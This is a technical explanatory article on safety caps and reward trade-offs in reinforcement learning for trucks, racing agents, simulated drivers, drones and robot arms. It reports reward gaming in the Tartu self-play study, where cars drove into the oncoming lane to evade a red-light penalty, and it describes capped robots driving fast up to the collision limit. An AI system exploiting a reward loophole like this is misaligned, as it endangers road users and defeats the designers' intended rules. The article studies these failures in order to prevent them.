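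Their remedy is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that combines three terms:

λ = max(0, K_P × (N − d) + K_I × I + K_D × R)

The proportional term responds to the current violation, N − d. The integral term uses I, the running total of violations, which can't go below zero. The derivative term uses R, the rise in N since the last update, or zero if N has fallen, so this term responds to a rising collision rate before the robot reaches the cap. K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term.

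To see the difference, take a cap of 5, K_P = K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 0.2. Suppose the robot had two collisions per run before the first row and has the same later results under both rules:

| Collisions per run | λ with the integral term only | λ with all three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The PID rule starts to penalise collisions while the robot is still under the cap, and stops as soon as the robot is well below the cap again.

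Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. With the plain update, costs oscillated or overshot in most of the tasks. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and the derivative term could prevent the overshoot. A larger K_I alone also reduced violations, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and the robots earned less reward. With the proportional term, rewards stayed high over a wide range of settings. The researchers did four training runs for each setting and tuned the PID terms by hand.

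*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that the running total in PID control grows very quickly if the cap is tight and the untrained policy is unsafe. It replaces the total with a weighted average of violations, which can't build up in this way. But the average fades to zero when the robot stays exactly at the cap, and the penalty fades with it. If holding the robot at the cap takes a positive λ, the robot should settle slightly above the cap under this rule. Stooke and colleagues keep the full total because it removes such lasting violations.

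### Carrying the multiplier into operation

Even a well-tuned multiplier may never lead to a single policy that the company can keep. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that patrols three rooms. From the middle room the agent must go to one of the side rooms, and from a side room it can stay or return to the middle. It must spend at least a third of its time in each side room and as much of the rest as possible in the middle.

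The best policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability in every room. But with multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ on the side rooms, the agent spends half its time in the middle room if both are below 1. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent stays in that room forever. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every policy scores the same. No choice of multipliers makes the best policy the only optimal one, and an engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment will probably get a wrong policy.

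Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the multipliers an input to the policy, much like the weights of a preference-conditioned policy, and keep updating them after training. If a patrol robot has spent too little time in one room, the multiplier for that room rises and the robot goes there. Each multiplier in effect records how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability one, and that the expected reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest possible violation in one step.

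In a larger simulation, an agent had to divide its time among four regions. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met all the requirements. Continuing ordinary training during operation would also meet the long-run averages, but reacts slowly. In the three-room problem, one multiplier passed the switching point after about 382,000 updates, but the policy did not change until about 390,000.

A delivery robot built this way would count its collisions and drive fast whenever the count was below the limit, so the company would still lose its permit after the robot's first fast run.

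### Four kinds of limit

Constrained decision processes usually limit the average cost, which is often not what people mean by a safety limit. A designer can also limit the cost at each step, the worst outcomes, or the actions themselves.

| Limit on | Example | Usual guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost over a run | At most five collisions per run on average | After training; throughout training with cautious methods |
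| Expected cost at each step | At most 0.005 collisions on average in every hour | The same |
| Worst tail of outcomes | At most six collisions on average in the worst 10% of runs | After training, as far as test runs can show |
| Individual actions | No acceleration when the robot couldn't stop in time | From the first training step, if the model of the world is right |

A stepwise limit prevents a robot from concentrating its permitted harm in one part of the run. Suppose fast driving causes one collision per 100 hours and slow driving causes none. A robot that drives fast for the first 500 hours and slowly afterward averages five collisions per run, so it meets a cap of five. But during those 500 hours it averages 0.01 collisions an hour, twice the stepwise limit in the table. A robot that chooses between A and C by coin toss at the start of the run would meet the stepwise limit, because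 it averages 0.005 collisions in every hour across runs. So a limit on the expected cost of each step doesn't protect people who meet the robot on a fast run.

The usual measure for the worst tail is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a random cost Z it equals

CVaR = the minimum over t of t + E[ max(0, Z − t) ] / α

With α = 10%, the coin toss between A and C has a CVaR of 10, because every run in its worst tenth has ten collisions. B has a CVaR of 6. If CVaR is capped at 6, B is the best choice even if the robot may pick among A, B and C at random before each run. Using A in 6% of runs and C in the rest already reaches the cap and yields only 2.6 deliveries an hour. A cap on CVaR can therefore select B, which multipliers on average collisions never select.

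Tail limits need a lot of data, however. If α is 1%, a test of 1,000 runs estimates the CVaR from only ten of them. CVaR is also still an average, so it can stay below the cap even if a few runs are extremely bad. A robot with 20 collisions in 1% of runs and four in all others has a CVaR of 5.6 at α = 10%, below the cap of 6.

Limits on actions, by contrast, use knowledge about the robot's surroundings, so they can apply before any harm appears in the averages. An action mask removes forbidden actions from the list before the policy chooses. A shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Paternain and colleagues describe a related technique that moves the chosen action to the nearest point in a set of safe actions. The NAVER café robot has a simple shield that stops it whenever it predicts a collision within one second.

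Suppose a robot drives at 3 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 3 × 0.2 + 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.85 metres to stop. A shield could make it brake whenever a stationary obstacle was closer than that, whatever action the policy chose. A mask or shield must also check more than the next step, because a robot can enter a narrow passage safely and then find that every available action leads to a collision. If the check is complete and the model is correct, the robot never hits a stationary obstacle, even in its first hour of training. This guarantee doesn't cover moving obstacles, such as a child running out from behind a parked car, and a shield that allowed for every such event might never let the robot leave the depot.

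### Several objectives under a cap

Even after safety has become a limit, a robot may have several goals, such as delivering quickly and saving electricity. The designer then needs the safe Pareto front, which is the set of results from policies that meet every cap and aren't dominated by any other policy that does. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) warns that one can't find this front by deleting the unsafe policies from the ordinary Pareto front.

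Suppose the cap is five collisions per run and the robot has three new policies. E cuts through crowds, F takes long detours around them, and G drives slowly.

| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Electricity per run (kWh) | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 50 | 9 |
| F | 8 | 60 | 5 |
| G | 3 | 40 | 2 |

E dominates F on deliveries and electricity, so the ordinary front contains only E and G. Removing E because of its collisions leaves only G, which makes 3 deliveries an hour. But F also meets the cap, and G doesn't dominate it, so the safe front includes both F and G. Randomising between E and G doesn't make up for the loss of F, because their fastest mixture within the cap makes only 6 deliveries an hour. A company that learned an ordinary Pareto front and applied its safety rule afterwards would have discarded F, its best policy, before checking for safety.

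Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, search for the safe front directly with an algorithm called CoMOGA. It uses no multiplier that has to keep up with the policy from one update to the next. At each update it looks for the smallest change Δ to the network's parameters that satisfies two sets of conditions:

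gᵢ · Δ ≥ ωᵢeᵢ for every objective i

Nₖ + bₖ · Δ ≤ dₖ for every cap k

Here gᵢ is the gradient of objective i, ωᵢ is the user's preference for it, and eᵢ is the most that a step of the permitted length could improve it. Nₖ is the current cost and bₖ is its gradient. If the policy already exceeds a cap, CoMOGA drops the conditions on the objectives and only reduces the cost.

One example is a controller with two parameters, whose gradients are (1, 0) for speed, (0, 1) for saving energy and (2, −1) for collisions. The robot has 4.9 collisions per run under a cap of 5, and the user's preferences require gains of 0.1 in speed and 0.05 in energy. The change (0.1, 0.05) would add 0.15 collisions and break the cap. CoMOGA uses (0.1, 0.1), which adds 0.1 collisions, just reaching the cap, and saves more energy than required. With 5.5 collisions, it would use (−0.2, 0.1), which slows the robot down.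 If a change exceeds the permitted step length, the algorithm shortens it but keeps its direction.

Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on simulated two-legged and four-legged robots that had to follow speed commands and save energy, with caps related to balance, body height and foot timing. CoMOGA stayed within every cap and had the highest hypervolume and the lowest sparsity on these tasks. On each of four navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, it again stayed within the caps and had the highest hypervolume.

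The comparison there included LP3, which extends Abdolmaleki and colleagues' MO-MPO to handle caps by adjusting preferences. LP3 and another method, PD-MORL, each exceeded a cap in at least one of these tasks. CAPQL with a Lagrange multiplier met the caps but did poorly on the two tasks with a single robot. The legged-robot results are averages of five runs, and the shaded bands around them show only a quarter of the standard deviation, which makes the methods look more consistent than they were.

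While the policy is within the caps, CoMOGA makes no update that is expected to worsen any objective. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its policies may therefore cover only a narrow part of the front, because moving from a fast policy to an economical one means giving up speed. According to Li, Shu and colleagues, a later constrained method by Gu and colleagues (2025) has a proven bound on its expected violations that shrinks as 1/√T after T rounds of learning. The method may still break the caps during learning.

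### Staying within the cap while learning

A robot that learns on real streets can hurt people before its training ends. Constrained Policy Optimization (2017) restricts each update so that the policy nearly satisfies the safety limit throughout training. Stooke and colleagues note that the algorithm requires a slow search at every update, and that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in an earlier comparison on Safety Gym.

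Designers can also train against a stricter limit than the real one, such as 4.5 collisions instead of 5, so that small errors don't push the policy past the real limit. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses such a margin in its proofs. Its guarantee covers the trained policy, not the robot's training runs.

Li, Shu and colleagues extend the guarantee to every policy that the robot runs during learning, for problems with several objectives. Their algorithm, CSTRL, needs to know one policy that is strictly below every cap, and that policy's costs. In each episode it does the following:

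1. It estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from the runs so far, with a margin of error for each.
2. It uses high estimates of the rewards to find a promising new policy, so that the robot tries actions it knows little about.
3. It calculates the highest cost U that this policy could plausibly have.
4. If U is above the cap d, it runs the known safe policy, with cost s, instead of the new one with probability (U − d)/(U − s).

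Suppose the cap is five collisions, the known safe policy C has none, and the new policy could have up to U = 8. CSTRL then runs C with probability 3/8, so the average is at most 5/8 × 8 = 5 collisions. As the estimates improve, U falls and CSTRL runs C less often.

With high probability, every policy that CSTRL runs has "zero violation", meaning that its expected costs stay within the caps, both for a whole run and for a single step. The algorithm makes its random choice at the start of an episode and keeps to it, so the robot in the example could still have eight collisions in one run.

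CSTRL scores policies with the smooth Chebyshev rule and measures shortfalls from the best results that safe policies can reach. In the example with E, F and G, the target for deliveries is therefore F's 8, not E's 10. Every point on the safe front is the best choice for some positive weights. The distance from the best score shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The bound on this distance also depends on how far the known safe policy is below the cap. Halving this margin quadruples the bound's main term, so the robot needs 16 times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

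A second version explores once without the user's preferences, then uses the same data to compute a safe policy for any preference. Li, Shu and colleagues also relax the need for prior knowledge. If the company has a safe policy but doesn't know the policy's costs, the robot first runs it until it has a reliable estimate of them, and the guarantee still holds. If no safe policy is known, the robot has to find one by trial and may break the caps while doing so, but the total violation stays below a constant however long training continues.

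These results are mathematical, with no experiments. They apply to finitely many states and actions and to policies that may randomise. The requirement for a safe starting policy is also harder to meet than it looks. Li, Shu and colleagues suggest a rule-based driving controller with strict speed limits, but someone still has to show that it is below the cap on the streets where the robot will learn.

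### Objections to caps

Capping collisions at five instead of six is as much a value judgement as choosing a weight. Paternain and colleagues confirm that caps and weights trace out the same Pareto front, so every cap implies a trade-off rate between deliveries and collisions. For the robot with the speed dial, a cap of 2.5 collisions gives 5 deliveries an hour and a multiplier of 1, or 1,000 deliveries per collision. A cap of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 5, or 5,000 deliveries per collision. A city could ask the company to publish this rate.

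A cap has the advantage that people can discuss and check it. An inspector can count collisions. Under a cap, multiplying the delivery reward by ten also doesn't change which policy is best. It is easier to choose caps that give different policies than to choose weights that do. Caps of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 collisions give the speed-dial robot 4.5, 6.3, 7.7, 8.9 and 10 deliveries an hour, whereas three of the nine evenly spaced weights tried earlier produced the same policy.

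A cap can also be impossible to meet. People sometimes walk into a robot that is standing still, so perhaps no policy on a busy street averages fewer than 0.5 collisions per run. If the cap is 0.1, the multiplier keeps rising after every batch, and the robot ignores its deliveries and still breaks the cap. A designer can test for this by first training one policy purely to avoid collisions. If even that policy breaks the cap, the company shouldn't operate the robot there under that limit. Training with a weighted sum would have produced a robot without revealing this problem.

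The most serious weakness of a cap is that, like the safety threshold in lexicographic ordering, it doesn't reward a robot for being safer than required. When collisions are below the cap, the multiplier falls and the robot speeds up until it reaches the cap. Under a cap of six, for example, B ranks above a policy with 5.9 deliveries an hour and two collisions. Designers can fix this by keeping a small penalty on collisions in addition to the cap. With a penalty of 0.1 deliveries an hour per collision, B scores 5.4 and the safer policy scores 5.7. The designer has to choose the penalty by judgement, like any other weight, but it only affects the choice among policies that already meet the cap.

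## What happened in driving and other robotics

A trucking company can look up most of the prices that a delivery robot's designer has to invent. It knows its drivers' wages, its electricity rate, and how much of a collision's cost it must pay under its insurance contract. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) used such figures to train a simulated 44-tonne electric truck. All three are at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, and Pathare also works for the truck maker Volvo.

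### A truck with its rewards in euros

The truck drives 3 km along a three-lane motorway among cars and other trucks. Its reward vector has three entries:

- safety: plus €4.41 for reaching the destination, minus €1,000 for a collision
- time: minus the driver's wage, at €50 an hour
- energy: minus the cost of electricity, at €0.50 per kilowatt-hour

One network takes the three reward weights as input. Training combines the rewards in a weighted sum, and the linear support method selects which weights to train on.

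The €1,000 is the owner's share of an insurance claim. It equals 20 hours of the driver's wages and leaves out whatever the insurer and any injured people lose. Knox and colleagues' comparison with a parked vehicle gives the crash risk that this reward allows. With equal weights and no discounting, a trip at the cheapest speed costs €3.68 and earns €0.73 overall. A parked truck pays €2.78 in wages before the time limit, and a crash halfway costs about €1,001.84. Driving at crash risk q scores the same as parking when

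0.73(1 − q) − 1,001.84q = −2.78

which gives q = 0.35%, or one crash per 860 km. That is about 840 times stricter than the best driving reward that Knox and colleagues examined. Human drivers still do far better, since they typically cover hundreds of thousands of kilometres between reported crashes. Discounting weakens the penalty further. The study used a discount factor of 0.98 per decision, with most decisions one second apart, so a crash a minute ahead counts for only 30% of its cost.

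A collision also ends the trip, which stops the wage and electricity costs. A crash after ten seconds at full speed leaves the total at about 30 cents, so the trip looks inexpensive on a graph of driver cost against energy cost. To keep early crashes from distorting their results, Pathare and colleagues kept only policies without a collision. They tested the network with 500 evenly spaced sets of weights, at five trips each, on an empty road and in medium and heavy traffic.

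The filter removes trucks that crash but not trucks that hardly move. On the empty road, two of the 19 policies on the front averaged less than 2 m/s and never arrived. They used little electricity because they covered only about 350 metres. Per metre, they cost more than five times as much as the policies that finished. In medium traffic, 11 of the 22 policies on the front arrived on all five trips, and in heavy traffic 5 of 17 did.

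The empty road allows a check against theory. From the study's figures, a 3 km trip at a constant speed of v metres per second costs, in euros,

41.7/v + 0.0015v² + 1.08

The wage cost falls as speed rises, the cost of air resistance rises with the square of speed, and rolling resistance costs the same at any speed. The total is lowest at 24.04 m/s, where it is €3.68. The cheapest learned policies that reached the destination cost €3.74, but they drove at only about 21 m/s. The formula gives €3.73 at that speed, so the total barely changes between 21 and 24 m/s, and a cost close to the minimum is weak evidence that the agent found the right speed.

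Faster learned policies cost more than the formula predicts. At 23 m/s the cost was €4.15 instead of €3.68, because the policies used about 25% more electricity than a truck at constant speed. Pathare and colleagues suggest that small changes in speed, which take more energy at high speed, explain part of the excess. A company that relied on these policies would run its trucks about 11 km/h slower than the formula recommends because the policies drive wastefully, not because it preferred safety.

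Every second or so, the network picks one of eight commands, such as raising the target speed by 1 m/s, setting the gap to the vehicle ahead at one, two or three seconds, or changing lanes. It doesn't control the pedals or the steering wheel itself. A standard car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, turns the speed commands into acceleration and braking.

A separate safety filter masks dangerous lane changes. A lane change takes four seconds, and the truck occupies parts of both lanes for much of that time. The filter therefore checks the gap to the vehicle ahead in the old lane, the gap to the vehicle ahead in the new lane, and the gap to the vehicle behind in the new lane. Each must be at least

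s₀ + Tv + vΔv / (2√(ab))

where v is the speed of the following vehicle and Δv is how fast it is closing in. The minimum gap at standstill is s₀, T is a safe time gap, and a and b are rates of acceleration and comfortable braking.

Pathare and colleagues trained the truck with and without the filter in medium traffic, for 500,000 steps each. Without the filter, the front contained fewer collision-free policies, and the ones that usually reached the destination cost more. This supports the filter, but the comparison gives no collision rates, so it doesn't show how many crashes the filter prevents. Both versions also used the same car-following formula, so the experiment can't show how safe the network would be without any fixed rules.

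### Teaching a racing car manners

Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that Sony AI built for a PlayStation racing game, had no such filter. It controlled the throttle, brake and steering directly, ten times a second. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes training it to beat the best human players without ramming them. Its reward function was a hand-tuned weighted sum that rewarded progress and overtaking and penalized leaving the track, hitting walls and touching other cars.

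Speed alone was the easier part. In time trials in July 2021, Sophy beat a leading human player on each of three tracks.

| Track | Best human lap (seconds) | Sophy's lap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 107.964 | 106.417 |
| Maggiore | 114.466 | 114.249 |
| Sarthe | 194.888 | 193.080 |

Without the penalty for leaving the track, the agent's laps were slower and it stayed within bounds less often. A safety term can make a robot faster if it discourages mistakes that also slow the robot down.

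Racing against people was harder because stewards, the human judges, penalise only the driver at fault, and their rules are vague. The game signalled to the agent when cars touched, but not who was to blame. Wurman and colleagues first tried to calculate blame from the situation, so that the agent would lose points only for collisions it had caused. Stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. The researchers then penalised every collision regardless of fault, and added an extra penalty for running into a car from behind, proportional to the square of the difference in speed.

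On Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, even this wasn't enough to prevent collisions, and raising the general collision penalty made the agent timid. Wurman and colleagues solved this by keeping that penalty unchanged and adding another for unsporting collisions. It applied when the agent hit an opponent from behind, sideswiped one on a straight, or was in a collision in a bend, unless an opponent had run into it from behind. The agent could then race closely while losing more points for the kinds of contact that stewards punish, a distinction that a single weight on all collisions couldn't make.

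The choice of opponents also changed the balance. Training only against the game's built-in drivers made agents too aggressive, while training against aggressive opponents made them less competitive. Copies of Sophy were poor training opponents because they drove too precisely. A human may brake a fraction of a second early for a difficult corner, and an agent that has never encountered this will hit the car in front and be blamed for the collision. The researchers therefore mixed older agents and built-in drivers into the training races.

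Wurman and colleagues also adjusted the trade-off after training. They had saved thousands of policies during training, and first kept those on the Pareto front of lap time, collisions and leaving the track. They ran these policies through driving tests and tournaments, and a committee studied the scores and videos. Test drivers then raced against the remaining candidates and reported how they behaved. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the committee chose a policy that the test drivers found acceptable. After 2,100 metres, the agent switched to a slightly more competitive one.

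In July 2021, a team of four Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. In October it won the rematch by 104 to 52. The rewards had changed only slightly, while the network had grown and the training and opponents had improved, so the turnaround can't be attributed to a better balance of weights. In the October race at Sarthe, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, and the human team received one penalty and two warnings. In a game, such contact loses a driver a few seconds, so designers can tolerate a collision rate that would be unacceptable on a road.

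### Self-play with a different reward for every driver

Self-play, in which copies of one policy learn by interacting with each other, lets researchers simulate enormous amounts of traffic without programming the other drivers. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues gave every simulated driver different reward weights to avoid Sophy's problem with identical practice partners. In Gigaflow, the simulator they built at Apple, one network controls up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on a map.

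Each agent's reward combines terms for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. The simulator draws the weights on these terms at random and gives them to the agent as an input. Some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. An agent can see its own weights but not other agents' weights, so it has to learn to cope with drivers whose intentions it doesn't know. After training, an engineer can change the driving style by changing the weights.

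One training run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a computer with eight graphics processors. Without further training, the policy beat specialised competitors on three driving benchmarks. The benchmarks define good driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights and penalises hard braking, so doing well on all three is better evidence of general skill than a high score on one.

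In nuPlan, the car had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed each one and blamed none on their policy. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four involved simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and the other two happened when other vehicles ran red lights. In Waymax, a simulator based on recorded Waymo drives, there were 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged five of them to be avoidable and their policy's fault.

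In a longer simulated test, where every vehicle ran the same policy, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. That is 17.5 years of continuous driving, which implies an average speed of about 20 km/h. Waymax scenes cover less than 100 metres each, so the five avoidable collisions there happened in under 4,400 km, a rate of at least one per 880 km. The Waymax scenes may be harder than ordinary driving, and faulty data contributed to some of the collisions. But the two rates differ by more than 3,000-fold, so the 3 million km figure can't be used to forecast incidents in traffic that the policy doesn't control.

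*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) examines this dependence on the surrounding traffic by testing planners trained by self-play with fixed rewards, both among copies of themselves and among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The difference in at-fault collisions between the two settings was larger for planners trained with extra terms for comfort and lane-keeping than for those with a simple reward. The paper describes random weights as an effective remedy, but notes that designers then have to search for a good distribution of weights instead of a good set. *Pictura* (2026), a newer driving simulator, also redraws most weights at the start of every episode and gives each agent its own weights as input.

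### What the weights changed

An attempt to build a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia gives the clearest measurements of what random weights do. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained drivers on a map of their own city, where they hope to run a real car. A driver gains 0.25 points for each waypoint, about five seconds apart, and a collision with another vehicle costs

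C × (1 + 0.1v)

where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s and C = 1, a collision costs 2 points, as much as eight waypoints or 40 seconds of driving. At C = 0.1, it costs 0.2 points, less than one waypoint. Such a driver gains by causing a certain collision if it would otherwise miss the next waypoint. From C = 0.5 upwards, a collision also ends the drive, so the driver loses all its later rewards too.

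Near the end of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one driver with C below 0.1, although only 19% of random pairs would include one. Such pairs therefore had about four times the collision rate of the rest. The most reckless drivers' collision rate hardly depended on how careful the other driver was. Raising one car's collision weight can't protect it from other drivers' carelessness, which is a problem for anyone who buys a cautious setting.

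The weight on leaving the road had little effect over most of its range. When the weight was very low, drivers left the road more often, but above 0.25 the rate stayed flat. An owner who raised it from 0.3 to 1 might expect much more safety but would get the same behaviour. As with the speed dial, the owner would learn more from a label showing measured results than from the weight.

For the benchmark tests, Sisask and colleagues set all the reward weights to their maximum. They trained two networks, one using a Transformer and the other a simpler design called Deep Sets. The Waymax results also include how far each car drove compared with the human driver in the original recording.

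| Driver | Distance compared with the human | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 100% | 0.6% |
| Gigaflow | 107% | 0.4% |
| Tartu, Transformer | 120% | 2.2% |
| Tartu, Deep Sets | 137% | 4.3% |

Among the three trained policies, those that drove further in the same time also crashed more. The policies differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that speed was the cause. Replaying the recorded human drives registers more collisions than Gigaflow's policy has, but errors in the recordings probably produce many of them. Waymax therefore can't measure collision rates much below 1% unless somebody checks the individual cases.

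On one set of CARLA routes, the Tartu Transformer scored 29 out of 100 and Gigaflow scored 93, but the Transformer hit vehicles no more often. It lost points mainly for breaking traffic rules. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations and attributed 84% to a mismatch between their definition of a violation and CARLA's. In the rest, the car swerved into the oncoming lane to avoid a penalty. Its reward penalised crossing the stop line at a red light, but that line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car could drive around it. A higher penalty for red lights would have increased the incentive to do this.

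The reward left out some traffic rules. In 64 staged scenes with a pedestrian walking over a crosswalk, the Transformer stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. In 63 scenes where a side road with a stop line met a main road, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59%. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome of only one scene. These cars avoid crashes by adjusting to each other, which works if every driver has learned the same behavior, but a human on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

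Sisask and colleagues conclude that their agents' collision and off-road rates are still too high for real streets. Their results don't refute Gigaflow, because their networks had a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and their Transformer trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. But the loophole and the ignored stop lines come from the reward, so more training may not remove them.

### Real drones, legs and arms

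None of these systems drove a real vehicle. Drones are a cheaper way to test the tradeoff between speed and crashes on real hardware, because a crash usually destroys only the drone. In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a policy called Swift in simulation and flew it on a real quadcopter against three human champions. The reward was a sum of terms for progress through the gates, keeping the next gate in the camera's view, and smooth control, minus a penalty for crashing.

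Swift won 15 of 25 races and flew the fastest race on record. Of its ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two were due to slower flying. Collisions therefore led to defeat in at least 32% of its races. A human pilot with a comfortable lead can slow down and fly safely to the finish. Swift's trade-off between speed and safety was fixed, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. Geles and colleagues' racing drones have an adjustable proximity coefficient, but using it tactically would require something to change it during the race.

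*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides control of a four-legged robot between two policies. One runs towards the goal as fast as it can, and with it the robot reached 3.1 m/s among obstacles. The other, a recovery policy, follows safer speed commands. A third network estimates whether the fast policy is about to hit something, and the robot switches to recovery when the estimate passes a threshold. An engineer can make the robot more cautious by lowering the threshold, without retraining. But the estimate is itself learned, so the robot has no warning of the kinds of collision that the network fails to recognise.

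Industrial arms that work beside people have stricter protection because their limits come from physics and medical data. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, describes two main ways to let an arm move near a person. In 2025, ISO added the specification's content to ISO 10218, the main robot safety standard.

The first way is to set the arm's minimum distance from the person according to its speed. Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and needs another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 metres, and the arm covers 0.25 metres (0.1 while reacting and 0.15 while stopping). The controller must therefore trigger a stop when the person is 0.89 metres away, plus a margin for sensor errors. A slower arm can let the person come closer before it stops.

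The other way allows contact but limits its force. The specification treats the body as a spring, which gives a maximum speed of

v = F / √(μk), with μ = 1 / (1/m_person + 1/m_robot)

F is the highest permitted force and k is the stiffness of the body part. For a brief blow to the chest, F is 280 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and the person's effective mass is 40 kg. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg may move at up to 0.63 m/s. If engineers cut its effective mass to 2.5 kg, the limit rises to 1.15 m/s. The lighter arm can move faster without doing more harm, which no choice of reward weights could achieve on the heavier one.

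Reinforcement learning can still determine how the arm moves within these limits. Factories normally enforce the limits in a separate safety controller, so a badly chosen reward weight can make the arm slow or clumsy but can't raise the permitted force. The permitted forces reflect a judgement about how much discomfort is acceptable, and the specification applies the same values to every worker. An arm holding a knife or a hot part needs other safeguards, because even a small force can cause a serious injury.

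### Changing the trade-off and enforcing a minimum

The systems differ in what an owner can change afterwards and in what keeps a bad choice from hurting someone.

| System | Can the trade-off change after training? | Safety layer outside the main policy | Tested on a real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | Yes, through three weights | Lane-change filter and car-following formula | No |
| Gran Turismo Sophy | Only by switching to another saved policy | None | No |
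| Gigaflow and Tartu drivers | Yes, through the reward weights | None described | No |
| Swift drone | No | None for collisions | Yes |
| Four-legged robot | Yes, through the switching threshold | Learned warning and recovery policy | Yes |
| Arm under ISO/TS 15066 | Only within the limits | Distance or force limit | Standard for real machines |

The vehicles with adjustable reward weights covered here ran only in simulation. Physical robots, such as the Disney dancing robot and the one in the navigation study by de Heuvel and colleagues, have also used adjustable weights, but at low speed or away from the public.

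The truck and the robot arm use the most sensible approach, because fixed rules keep the machine out of the worst situations and the weights affect only what it does within those rules. Sophy's designers could do without such rules because they had human judges, months of tuning and a harmless setting. The Tartu loophole is a good argument for a rule outside the reward, since a separate check for entering the oncoming lane at a red light would have caught the behaviour that the reward missed.

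### How many trips it takes to find a rare crash

The truck's policies had no collisions in five trips each, but this is very weak evidence that they are safe. If a policy crashes with probability p on each trip, independently of the others, the chance of n trips without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the crash rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

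For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Trips without a crash | Crash rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A truck that crashed on 45% of its trips would thus have a 5% chance of passing the test, and one that crashed on 20% would pass about a third of the time. Since Pathare and colleagues screened 500 sets of weights, even a small chance of passing could let several dangerous policies through. The problem gets worse if risky driving also costs less, because the dangerous policies that pass would then look especially good on the cost graph.

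A tester would need about 855 trips without a crash to show with 95% confidence that a policy's crash rate is below 0.35%, the reward's indifference point. Doing this for all 500 sets of weights would take some 427,000 trips, compared with the 2,500 that the researchers ran in each level of traffic. Testers would need fewer trips if they used the short tests to choose a few candidates and then gave each one a long test with new traffic. The trips used to choose a policy shouldn't count towards its safety record, because it was chosen partly through luck in those trips.

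Gigaflow's tests are much larger. Five avoidable collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes is about one per 8,800, with a 95% upper bound of about one per 4,200. The main source of error is now how the researchers classified collisions, rather than chance. If they misjudged only 5% of the 182 collisions they blamed on other causes, the number of avoidable ones would rise from five to 14. An independent panel that judged the videos without knowing which policy was driving would improve this estimate more than another 40,000 scenes would.

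Road deaths are so rare that even large fleets can't test for them directly. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years. At Gigaflow's training speed of 7.2 million km an hour, one eight-processor computer could simulate that distance in about 61 hours, for roughly $2,200. Simulation can supply the distance, but it can only produce the accidents that its traffic model allows. If the model never has a child run out from behind a van, more simulated driving won't show how the car would react.

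Testers can also save time by staging dangerous situations, as the CARLA routes do with scenarios based on American crash statistics. Suppose a child runs into the road once every 10,000 km and the car hits the child in 2% of those cases. Ordinary driving would produce one such accident per 500,000 km, while 100 staged tests would produce about two. To convert the result to a crash rate per kilometre, the tester must know how often the situation occurs on the roads where the car will drive, and that figure may be far less certain than the 2%.

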